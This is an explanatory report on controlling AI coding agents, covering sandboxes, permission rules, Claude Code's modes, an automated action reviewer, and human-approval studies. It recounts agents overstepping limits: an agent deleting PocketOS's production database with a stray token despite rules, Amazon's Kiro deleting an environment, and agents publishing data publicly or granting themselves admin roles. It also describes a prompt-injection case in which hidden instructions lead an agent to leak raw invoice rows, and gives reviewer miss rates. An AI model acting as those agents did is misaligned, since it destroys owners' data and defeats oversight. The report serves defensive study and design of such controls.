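An isolated environment limits what the agent can reach. The company could run the agent in a container, a closed-off part of a computer, with a copy of the database and no network connection to the real one. The deletion would then affect only the copy. Stray credentials also matter less, because the agent can't see the files that hold them or connect to the systems they open. The drawback is that someone has to configure each new tool or connection the agent needs. Isolation also doesn't protect anything the company puts inside the environment. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) notes that a sandbox may stop a command that would wipe a disk but cannot determine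 whether the user's task justifies sending an email.

Allow and deny rules are lists that the software running the agent checks before each action. A deny rule could stop a deletion command before it reached the database. Rules can be more selective than credentials. For example, they can let the agent clear a table of temporary records but require a person to approve deleting customer records. Their weakness is that they often work by matching text. Anthropic warns that a rule for a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) covers the form its agent usually produces and "isn't a security boundary around the program". A company that must prevent a deletion therefore needs a credential that doesn't permit it, or an isolated environment, as well as the rule.

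Spending and rate limits cap how much an agent can do. They would not have saved row 4821, because one deletion is below any sensible limit. If the agent had instead mistaken 3,000 customers for duplicates, a limit of 20 deleted rows an hour would have contained the damage. The limit has to count rows rather than commands, since one command can empty a table.

The same problem arises with money. Surapani and colleagues describe a travel agent program that may spend up to $1,500 on a flight to Tokyo and finds one for $847. A cap on each payment would allow this purchase, but without a second cap on the total, it would also allow ten payments of $1,400. It is much harder to add up what an agent has learned than to add up its payments. In a review of 89 sources, Surapani and colleagues found no mechanism that limits an agent's cumulative use of information to what its original task requires.

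The owner of a resource can require new authorisation for the most serious actions. For example, a database could hold any deletion of a customer record until its administrator confirms it through a channel the agent can't use, such as a message to the administrator's phone. This covers requests from every program that uses the database, whereas an approval prompt in the agent's own software covers only the actions that pass through that software. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used specification for connecting agents to tools, includes a related "step-up" procedure, in which an agent starts with narrow access and must obtain further authorisation when an operation requires more.

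An authorisation can also go out of date. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) describes a trading order that waits in a queue after approval. If the agent's trading limit falls in the meantime, the software that submits the order should reject it and require a new approval. Similarly, the administrator might approve the deletion of row 4821 at noon, before the customer places an order under that record at one o'clock. If the deletion runs at two, the approval is based on facts that are no longer true. Shajari tested this kind of check only in simulated trading, but the principle is easy to apply. An approval should name the exact action and expire soon, and the system should check it again when the action takes effect.

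Surapani and colleagues describe a trade-off that explains why one layer is rarely enough. Controls close to the model have more information about the task but less power to enforce a decision than controls close to the resource. For example, the agent's software may record that the developer asked only for an explanation, but a rule there may fail to match the command. The database can refuse any deletion but has no record of what the developer wanted.

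### Claude Code's permission modes

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, combines several of these layers. The user chooses a permission mode, which determines what the agent may do without asking. Anthropic documents six:

| Mode | What the agent may do without asking the user |
|---|---|
| Manual | Read files in the project and run a fixed set of read-only commands |
| Accept edits | Also edit, move and delete files inside the project |
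| Plan | Explore and propose changes, but edit nothing until the user approves the plan |
| Auto | Act unless an automated reviewer blocks the action |
| Don't ask | Take only actions that are read-only or that someone approved in advance; the software refuses the rest |
| Bypass permissions | Almost anything |

Auto is now the default for new interactive sessions in the terminal. Anthropic recommends bypass mode only in isolated environments where the agent cannot damage the host computer.

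The modes don't correspond exactly to the levels in the earlier table for a coding agent. In that table, the agent can edit files without approval but needs approval to delete a directory such as "old_runs". Accept-edits mode also allows the ordinary delete command inside the project, so the agent could remove "old_runs" without asking. To enforce the table's levels, the team would have to add a rule for deletions.

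Users and administrators can add such rules on top of a mode. A deny rule blocks an action, an ask rule forces a prompt, and an allow rule lets the action run. Claude Code checks them in that order and applies the first match, even if a later rule is more specific. A team that denies all commands for its cloud provider therefore can't make an exception for one harmless command by adding an allow rule. Deny rules apply even in bypass mode. Administrators can also impose rules or switch off bypass mode through managed settings, which users cannot override.

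Claude Code itself enforces these rules, whatever the model attempts. Text in the agent's instruction file affects what the agent tries to do, but not what the software permits. If the user writes "don't push" in auto mode, the automated reviewer treats this as a reason to block the agent from sending its changes to the shared code. But the reviewer rereads the conversation at each check, so the block can lapse if the software has dropped the message to shorten a long session. For a guarantee, Anthropic advises adding a deny rule.

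Claude Code does not enforce plan mode's block on edits in terminal sessions where the user has made bypass mode available. The model is still instructed not to edit, but if it tries, the edit goes ahead. The screen shows plan mode whether or not the block is enforced.

### How users widen permissions

In Manual mode, a prompt for a shell command can include the option "Yes, and don't ask again". If the user chooses it, Claude Code saves an allow rule for all future sessions in that project. Users can also write rules themselves. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a rule by hand that allowed some shell commands. About 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% had rules that did the same in practice, such as permission to run anything in Python. A Python program can delete files,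 send data or start other programs, so a rule that seems to cover one tool allows nearly everything the user's account can do.

The share of users with hand-made rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Sixty-two percent of users had either used bypass mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25 percent of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default, and they support that decision. They don't show how many users were at risk. Some of the bypass sessions may have run in containers, where the mode is appropriate, and a broad rule does less harm on a machine that holds nothing valuable. Still, the figures are a problem for any organisation that relies on Manual mode. Even if its policy requires a person to approve every command and all its developers use the right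 mode, a Python rule saved months ago may let the agent run most commands without approval, which makes the actual permission level much higher than the policy allows.

Auto mode partly corrects this by suspending rules broad enough to let arbitrary code run, but those rules return when the user switches to another mode. For a lasting fix, an administrator can make managed settings the only source of permission rules.

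### When a credential exceeds the level

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*. Permission rules were not the main problem. Jer Crane, the company's founder, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in staging, an environment for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume.

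It did this with a token it found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains at Railway, the company that hosted its data, but the token could also delete live storage. The deletion took one request and nine seconds. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental businesses had no record of their bookings.

Crane writes that both Cursor's instructions and his own project rules told the agent not to take destructive actions unless asked. The agent later listed the rules it had broken, in what he calls a confession. A model's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of why it acted, but Crane's conclusion that "system prompts are advisory, not enforcing" doesn't depend on it.

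In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab reports that the company recovered all the data. Crane had expected to lose everything newer than a three-month-old backup. Crane says that Railway's tokens could not be narrowed at all, while Abdelwahab says that narrower ones existed but the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. The narrower tokens he describes are limited to one workspace, project or environment. A token restricted to staging would have protected the live data, but one for managing the live site's domains might not have, because he mentions no token limited to that operation.

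Almost every layer was missing. The token was too powerful, and the agent's test environment was not isolated from the file that held the token or from the live system. Crane also complains that Railway had no rate limit, but the deletion took only one request, which a rate limit would not have stopped. Railway's interface for programs did not require confirmation from the owner, which could have stopped it. Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours so that people could undo them, and Railway has now extended the delay to requests from programs.

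Companies may say this kind of failure has little to do with AI. In December 2025, a cost-tracking service at Amazon's cloud business had an outage. The Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had chosen to delete and recreate an environment, according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*. Amazon blamed a misconfigured role (a set of access rights) and said that any tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The Stack quotes an Amazon employee who told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention" and that the result was "entirely foreseeable". Both accounts may be right. Excess permissions are dangerous whoever holds them, but an engineer may never think of using them, while an agent may try them to finish the job. Amazon has since required peer review for production access.

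### Auditing the level in force

An organisation can find out what an agent can do by auditing its access directly. The audit requires someone who can see the agent's machine and the accounts it uses, and it has four steps.

1. **List the credentials.** Include every password, key and token that the agent can reach, even in files unrelated to its work. Check with the service that issued each one what it permits, since its name or original purpose may be misleading. PocketOS would have listed a "domains" token and discovered that it could delete storage.
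2. **Compare the rules with the policy.** For each action that the policy restricts, write down which credential, environment, rule or limit enforces the restriction. If the only entry is an instruction to the model, count the restriction as unenforced. In Claude Code, the command `/permissions` lists every rule and the file it comes from. Check the starting mode too, and any add-ons that can approve actions.
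3. **Attempt the forbidden actions in a safe copy.** The copy should have the same rules and equivalent credentials, but invented data and no connection to the live system. A person should make the attempt directly, because an agent that declines to delete a row shows only that the model followed its instructions this time. Test each layer separately. If a deny rule stops the deletion of row 4821, switch the rule off in the copy and see whether the database also refuses.
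4. **Remove the excess and repeat.** Revoke or narrow any credential that allows too much, delete broad rules, and run the failed tests again. Repeat the audit whenever someone adds a tool or token, or the agent's software changes. An audit of Claude Code from June 2026 would have recorded Manual as the default mode, and by the end of August new sessions on most individual and team plans started in auto.

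## Asking a person for approval

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on how often people who use Claude Code refuse a dangerous action at an approval prompt.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked in a test environment built for the study, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic compared the testers with the automated reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode on the same commands.

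The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, while the automated reviewer stopped 937, or 89%. The 95% confidence interval for the testers' rate is about 11.6% to 15.8%, so chance can't explain the gap. The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat.

Catch rates this low raise the threshold above which asking is worth the cost. The earlier figure of $4,000 assumed a supervisor who catches half of the errors. At a catch rate of 13.6%, the threshold rises to about $14,700, and at 5% it is $40,000. Clicking without reading costs less than the $2 of time assumed in that calculation, but it also catches very few errors.

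One might hope that people and the automated reviewer would catch different commands. Anthropic's figures show how far they overlapped:

| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both the testers and the automated reviewer would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), only six more than the automated reviewer stopped alone. If the two had made their mistakes independently, testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the automated reviewer allowed. They caught six, which suggests that those commands were harder for people too. A person who answers every prompt is therefore a poor backup for the automated reviewer, though someone who saw only a few difficult cases might do better.

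The testers probably caught fewer destructive commands than developers would at work, because they had no stake in the code and some may have reasoned that a command couldn't do any harm in a test environment. On the other hand, knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. The size of these effects is unknown, but even if real stakes tripled the catch rate to 41%, the automated reviewer would still have stopped more than twice as many commands.

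Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the study can't show whether a careful seventh of the testers would catch nearly every such command or whether all testers are careful about a seventh of the time. An organisation would choose its supervisors better in the first case and change the job in the second. The decline during sessions points to the second. However, Anthropic does not report whether it placed the dangerous prompts at random, and the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

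The comparison may also make the automated reviewer look better than it is. The reviewer checks each action against what the user asked for, so a command swapped in by an experimenter, which may be unrelated to the task, may be easier to catch than an agent's own mistakes, which usually look like part of the job. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, in the announcement that made it the default, and did not report how many harmless commands the reviewer blocked in the same sessions. That number matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would have a perfect catch rate.

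The commands in the study were clearly dangerous, so a professional who read one would usually have recognised the danger. The study is therefore good evidence that most testers had stopped reading prompts closely, but weaker evidence of how either side would handle a subtle mistake.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant harm comparable to deleting rows from a production database. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action of at least that severity that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto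 mode. The rate was lower in auto mode at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, and that alone could produce a gap. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, 10 of which involve serious harm. If the safety systems flag 159 manual sessions and 417 auto sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4%, even though auto mode is no safer. The safety systems might well flag more auto sessions if, for instance, they flag any session in which the automated reviewer blocks an attempt.

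Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production systems, so manual sessions may have included more work that could cause serious harm. The production data involve real code and are consistent with the experiment, but they aren't enough to determine how much harm auto mode prevents.

### How people stop reading

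Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. An attentive developer whose agent is nearly always right would also approve nearly everything, so the rate doesn't prove that users are careless. It does explain how they become careless. A developer who spends 15 seconds reading each of 200 prompts spends 50 minutes in total, and on most days the reading changes nothing. Each harmless prompt makes reading the next one seem less worthwhile.

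Computer security researchers had documented this long before coding agents existed. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) summarises some of the main results. In a 2010 field experiment, Böhme and Köpsell found that people accept consent dialogs by rule of thumb when the dialogs look like familiar boilerplate. Felt and colleagues found in 2012 that few Android users paid attention to, or understood, the permissions an app requested at installation. People pay less and less attention to a warning as it is repeated, which is called habituation. It doesn't affect all warnings equally, since Akhawe and Felt found in a large 2013 field study that the effectiveness of browser warnings depended strongly on their design.

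Developers describe similar habits with agents. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers who use coding agents how often they approved seven types of action without close review. Sixty-four percent often did so for at least one type. The share for individual types ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

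Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote were about as likely as other developers to often approve some type of action without close review (61% against 67%, a difference well within chance). Approving actions without close review is a serious gap even for developers who check the code, because a command can delete data or leak a password without leaving any trace in the finished code.

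Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and click through more prompts. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more approval without close review for six of the seven types. The survey relies on volunteers' self-reports and can't show what caused what. Still, it gives little reason to expect that training developers on the risks of agents would fix the problem.

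Some prompts don't give even a careful reader enough information to judge a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run. Prompts like this speed up habituation, since a developer who can't judge a command even after reading it has less reason to read the next one.

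A long record of approvals is poor evidence that a person trusts the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that the approvals may instead reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver. If an organisation used such a record to justify a higher permission level, it could be giving the agent more freedom because its supervisor was not paying attention.

### Asking about plans instead of commands

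Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are asked to approve, compared with 3% of individual permission requests.

The figure for rejected plans shows that people read plans closely enough to disagree with them. It doesn't measure how many bad plans they approved, and a rejection isn't necessarily a caught error, since the user may have changed their mind or wanted to add a detail. This attention could be because a plan usually comes once per task, in ordinary language, before the agent has done work that a refusal would waste. It could also be because a plan concerns what the developer wants, which is what they know best.

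The survey by Wu and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Developers most often stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or had changed more than they requested (51%). Only 34% stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. When asked when they would like an agent to check in, 65% chose changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% chose ambiguous instructions.

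This suggests that an agent should ask a person about direction when it proposes a plan and about consequences just before an irreversible step, leaving most decisions in between to software. Approval of the plan can't replace asking again before an irreversible step. A developer could approve "Remove obsolete files" as a sensible part of tidying up a project without realising that the agent will count "old_runs" as obsolete.

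Approving a plan can also change the permission level. In Claude Code, the first option usually accepts the plan and starts the work in auto mode, while another accepts the plan but keeps manual approval of edits. A developer who picks the first option decides with one click both what the agent should do and who will check it.

### How the automated reviewer works

In auto mode, allow and deny rules first settle some of the agent's actions. Read-only actions and most edits to files inside the project then go ahead without a check. The automated reviewer handles the rest, mainly shell commands and network requests.

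For each of these actions, the automated reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's earlier actions and the project's instruction file. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't argue for a bad action. It also removes the contents of files and web pages that the agent has read, so that instructions hidden in them can't influence the decision. A separate check scans that material and warns the agent about anything suspicious. The drawback is that the reviewer loses context. If an agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up the ID or invented it.

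The automated reviewer then has to judge whether the user authorised this particular action, which is a stricter test than whether the action would help with the task. Telling the agent that it may "force-push" (overwrite the shared history of the code) is not enough, because the user also has to name the branch. By default, auto mode also blocks the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session. If the developer only asked the agent to tidy up, the reviewer should therefore stop it from deleting "old_runs".

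Anthropic described a two-stage design in March 2026. A fast first stage answered only yes or no and leaned towards blocking. A second stage reasoned about anything the first had flagged, then made the decision. In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. But in a set of real cases where an agent had overstepped, adding the second stage raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic accepted more missed dangers in return for far fewer interruptions, and an organisation with more to lose might choose differently.

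When the automated reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. The user gets a notification and can approve the action for another attempt. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the ordinary prompts return until the user approves the pending action. If the agent is running with nobody available to answer, the action doesn't run. Ask rules still force a prompt.

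These handovers all follow either a block or a rule that somebody wrote in advance. If the automated reviewer wrongly allows an action, no person hears about it, so a human supervisor is least likely to see the dangerous actions that the reviewer misses.

### How often it misses

Published tests of the automated reviewer give very different error rates. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, ran an independent test in April. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, worked with Anthropic on a two-week pilot that inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The table sets their results beside Anthropic's own:

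| Test | Dangerous actions | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 52 real cases of an agent overstepping | 17% |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | 5.7% |
| Ji and colleagues, April 2026 | Actions in deliberately ambiguous tasks | 81% |
| Apollo Research pilot, summer 2026 | Synthetic attacks | 12%, then 7% after changes |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | 1,053 commands swapped into prompts | 11% |

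The 17% figure is valuable because it comes from real mistakes, but it represents about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes dangers that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the automated reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), the reviewer took this to cover a force-push.

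Ji and colleagues tested this weakness much harder. They wrote 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target, the possible damage or the risk was not. The agents took 253 actions that changed something. More than a third of these never reached the automated reviewer because they were edits to files inside the project. Agents could often edit a file to achieve the same effect as running a command. Of the actions the reviewer checked, it missed 70% of the dangerous ones and blocked 32% of the harmless ones.

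Anthropic has since added many rules and changed the underlying model, so the 81% probably no longer describes the current product. But most edits inside the project still skip the check. The test also shows what can happen when a developer makes an ordinary, vague request, since developers often leave out the same details that Ji and colleagues did.

In the Apollo pilot, Anthropic strengthened the automated reviewer after studying one set of successful attacks, and Apollo then tested it on another set that Anthropic never received. The reviewer caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. This is better evidence of improvement than repeating the same test would have been. Apollo has its own interests in this market, but no obvious reason to overrate Anthropic's reviewer. Apollo Research's *From Research to Product* describes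 Watcher, a monitoring tool the company is building.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each on agents in auto mode, and none of the attacks succeeded against three recent Claude models. However, an average of only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against recent Claude models without the automated reviewer, so the result is better evidence of the models' resistance than of the reviewer's effectiveness. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote on his blog that he would love to believe the problem was solved but wanted more independent confirmation.

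Much of the variation arises because the automated reviewer does well when a command is plainly outside the user's request and badly when the request could be stretched to cover it. An organisation can help the reviewer by writing specific requests, and should test it on the organisation's own vague ones before relying on any published rate.

### Supervision, or something else to supervise?

The argument for calling the automated reviewer supervision is that it does a supervisor's job of stopping an agent's mistakes before they cause harm, and it doesn't get tired. Anthropic gives examples from its own staff's sessions. In one, an agent tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed. In another, an agent asked to set up read-only access to billing chose a role with full administrative control of the account. The automated reviewer stopped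 both.

Auto mode also lets agents do more, which brings extra risk. In the tester study, 86% of dangerous commands got past a person and 11% got past the automated reviewer. At those rates, an agent would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands in auto mode for the same number to get through. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode propose about 25% more code changes, far less than an eightfold increase. The margin would shrink quickly, though, if an organisation's tasks resembled those used by Ji and colleagues.

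The argument against the automated reviewer is that it is another AI system acting without a person's approval. By default, one Claude model checks another, and the two may share blind spots. A developer who misjudges a command usually damages only one project, whereas a flaw in the reviewer affects every session that relies on it. Somebody has to specify which servers and repositories the organisation trusts, notice when an update changes the reviewer's behaviour, and look for actions it should have stopped. The reviewer also can't be held responsible for a decision. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed an engineer at the software company Gusto, who said, "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens."

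An automated reviewer's override rate, or how often it blocks actions, doesn't measure what share of harmful actions it catches. At Gusto, about 10% of recent sessions included a block, which Vorwerck presents as evidence that the reviewer works. But at Anthropic's reported false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one block, if the errors are independent.

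Both arguments are largely right, because they concern different jobs. The automated reviewer can take over checking individual actions, and on present evidence it does this better than a person who clicks through every prompt. But it can't be responsible for the scheme, so somebody must supervise both the reviewer and the agent. That person needs to sample the actions the reviewer allowed as well as the ones it blocked, because any dangerous action it missed will be among those it allowed.

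Careful approval by a person is also still useful. Anthropic wrote in March that replacing a person who carefully reviews every action with the automated reviewer would be "arguably a regression", and its *Auto mode for Claude Code*, published at launch, still recommended using auto mode in isolated environments. The current documentation warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety". Vorwerck's customers seem to agree. The Gusto engineer checks each action himself when a session involves production infrastructure, and a manager at Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Their continued use of manual approval is stronger evidence because Vorwerck works for the vendor and chose satisfied customers.

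### Is automatic approval abdication?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) offers some evidence that a developer who stops approving actions has not necessarily given up supervising. Anthropic analysed interactive Claude Code sessions by users who had signed up after September 2025, when manual approval was still the default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions (a turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping).

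Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions to monitoring them. New users check each action beforehand, so they have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. A person who monitors well may control the outcome better than one who clicks "yes" 200 times.

The figures only partly support that interpretation. Interruptions nearly doubled, but even experienced users left about 91% of turns alone. Many interruptions had nothing to do with errors. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). In 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in another 14% the user already had enough help or wanted to take the next step personally. Preventing a dangerous action is not among the common reasons listed. An interruption rate shows that someone is paying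 attention, but it doesn't measure what share of the agent's mistakes they catch.

Other explanations are possible, and Anthropic acknowledges several of them. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more human input. The default settings pushed new users towards approving each action, so part of the shift may come from the product's design. The two trends are also averages across users, so the people who approve everything automatically may not be the same people who interrupt more.

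Wu and colleagues looked for signs that developers who give agents more autonomy compensate for it, and found none. Those developers tended to examine the remaining approval requests less closely and were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access. However, 57% of all respondents said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Together, the two studies suggest that experienced users monitor whether the work is going in the right direction but pay less attention to individual risky actions.

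Monitoring is a reasonable replacement for approval only when the action is slow or reversible. A developer who sees an agent rewriting the wrong part of a program can stop it and restore the old version. But the agent that deleted PocketOS's production data did so in nine seconds, too fast for someone who checks in now and then to interrupt.

Anthropic also concludes from the study that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action, because this would create friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits". Anthropic sells agents, so it benefits if there is no such rule. But its later experiment with testers supports the conclusion, because at a catch rate of 13.6%, required approvals would mostly just record that people had consented.

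### Writing a prompt worth reading

If prompts are to catch anything, they should be rare, state the consequence, and come before the step that nobody can undo.

It is hard to say how rare approval prompts should be. The testers caught fewer problems after 50 prompts, which suggests that hundreds per day are too many, but they caught few even at the start, so showing them fewer of the same prompts wouldn't be enough. How often a prompt deserves a refusal probably matters more. A developer who finds something to change in a third of requests has a reason to keep reading them. According to Vorwerck, before auto mode existed, an engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, built a prototype that automatically approved the routine 90% of actions and sent anything sensitive to a person. Prompts also need to be rare enough for the supervisor's workload. A separate difficulty is that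 people tend to miss dangers they seldom meet.

The second rule has some direct experimental support. Hossain and colleagues studied requests that look harmless on their own but complete something the user has forbidden. In their example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so a person reading a conventional approval prompt would see no reason to refuse.

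Eighty volunteers each saw one of four kinds of prompt and judged six harmless and six harmful requests. The first prompt briefly described the action. The second added exact details, such as the file and recipient. The third added the user's original instruction and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third, but linked the relevant steps and summarized the result in a sentence, for example that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows.

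| Prompt | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| Consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from supplying the missing facts. Stating the consequence seems to have helped further and saved time, but with only 20 people per prompt, the difference from the full log could be due to chance. The stated consequence gave no advantage over the full log when the harm depended on a chain of several steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 of these harmful requests with either prompt. Better prompts took about twice as long to answer as the short description, so an organisation can use them only if it asks for approval less often.

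The catch rate with the short description was 45%, over three times the rate in Anthropic's experiment. However, half of the requests in this study were harmful, which would keep anyone alert, and the participants answered only twelve. The study shows how well people judge prompts they read, but it doesn't show whether they would still be reading them after a month.

For "old_runs", a prompt that follows these rules might read:

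> Permanently delete "old_runs"? It contains 1,140 measurement files from the past six months, and none of them are backed up. You asked the agent to "tidy up the project". You can keep the directory, move it to the archive, or delete it.

This prompt gives the developer the facts that the directory's name left out. It also makes refusal easy, because moving the files instead would still tidy the project. *Let the Agent Do It?* similarly recommends showing whether an action can be undone. The facts should come from the file system and the backup records, since an agent that has misunderstood the directory will describe it wrongly. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but incorrect summary could itself cause automation bias, so the developer should be able to open the evidence behind each statement. The prompt should also state when the software can't tell whether a backup exists.

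It is usually best to ask for approval just before the harm becomes permanent, because by then the software can work out what the action will do. The agent could move "old_runs" to a holding folder without asking, and need approval only to empty that folder at the end of the week. The developer then answers one question instead of many small ones, and has a few days to notice if any of the files are still needed. A payment or an email has no equivalent of a holding folder, so the agent has to ask before sending it.

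According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, agents are designed to look for another way when someone denies a request, so the software must also enforce the refusal on the files themselves, whichever command the agent tries next.

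## Giving supervisors time, attention, skill and authority

Even a well-written approval prompt works only if the person answering it has time to read it, enough attention to notice a problem, the skill to judge it, and the authority to refuse without being punished. Some laws require organisations to train and empower supervisors, but in practice workloads, targets and shift patterns determine whether supervisors have these things.

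### Time

A supervisor who receives 600 cases in a seven-hour day has 42 seconds for each. If a careful review takes three minutes, the supervisor can finish 140 a day. The other 460 will be delayed, approved unread, or reviewed hastily.

The three minutes should be an average that includes difficult cases. If nine cases in ten take three minutes and the tenth takes fifteen, the average is 4.2 minutes and the daily limit falls to 100 cases. The 600 cases then need six supervisors, before allowing for breaks, busy days or sick leave. An organisation that can afford only one supervisor should send that person the 100 cases where a mistake would do the most harm, and find another safeguard for the rest.

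Doctors at Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, reportedly had a workload that left little time to review each claim they denied. Cigna's PxDx software, short for "procedure to diagnosis", checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is one for which Cigna considers the test or treatment necessary. If it is, Cigna pays; otherwise a medical director, who is a doctor working for Cigna, signs off on the denial. In 2023 ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation working with The Capitol Forum, reported that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor said it took 10 seconds to do 50 at a time.

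The 300,000 denials took about 100 hours, at 1.2 seconds each. They would have taken 15,000 hours at three minutes each, which is full-time work for more than 50 doctors over the same two months. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in that period, or about 3,000 per working day.

Doctors might not have caught many more errors by working more slowly because, according to former employees, the process did not show them the patient's records. One patient, himself a physician, had a $350 vitamin D test for bone pain. The test confirmed a deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay. It rejected his first appeal because he had no previously documented deficiency, which he would have needed a test to document. An outside doctor read his medical record and overturned the decision seven months after the test.

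The process was fast because careful denials are expensive. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, with a nurse and a doctor involved, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had simply paid many small claims. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list and estimated that this would deny 17,800 claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. An ordinary review would probably have cost more, so the denials would have saved money only if doctors spent very little time on them.

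Cigna disputes much of this account. In a public statement, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as software that matches codes, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm". Cigna says it uses the process for only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and automatically pays 94% of claims for them. The review happens after treatment, so it doesn't stop anyone from receiving care. Doctors can resubmit a claim with a corrected code, and those in Cigna's network should not bill the patient for a denied one. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says that medical directors review the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

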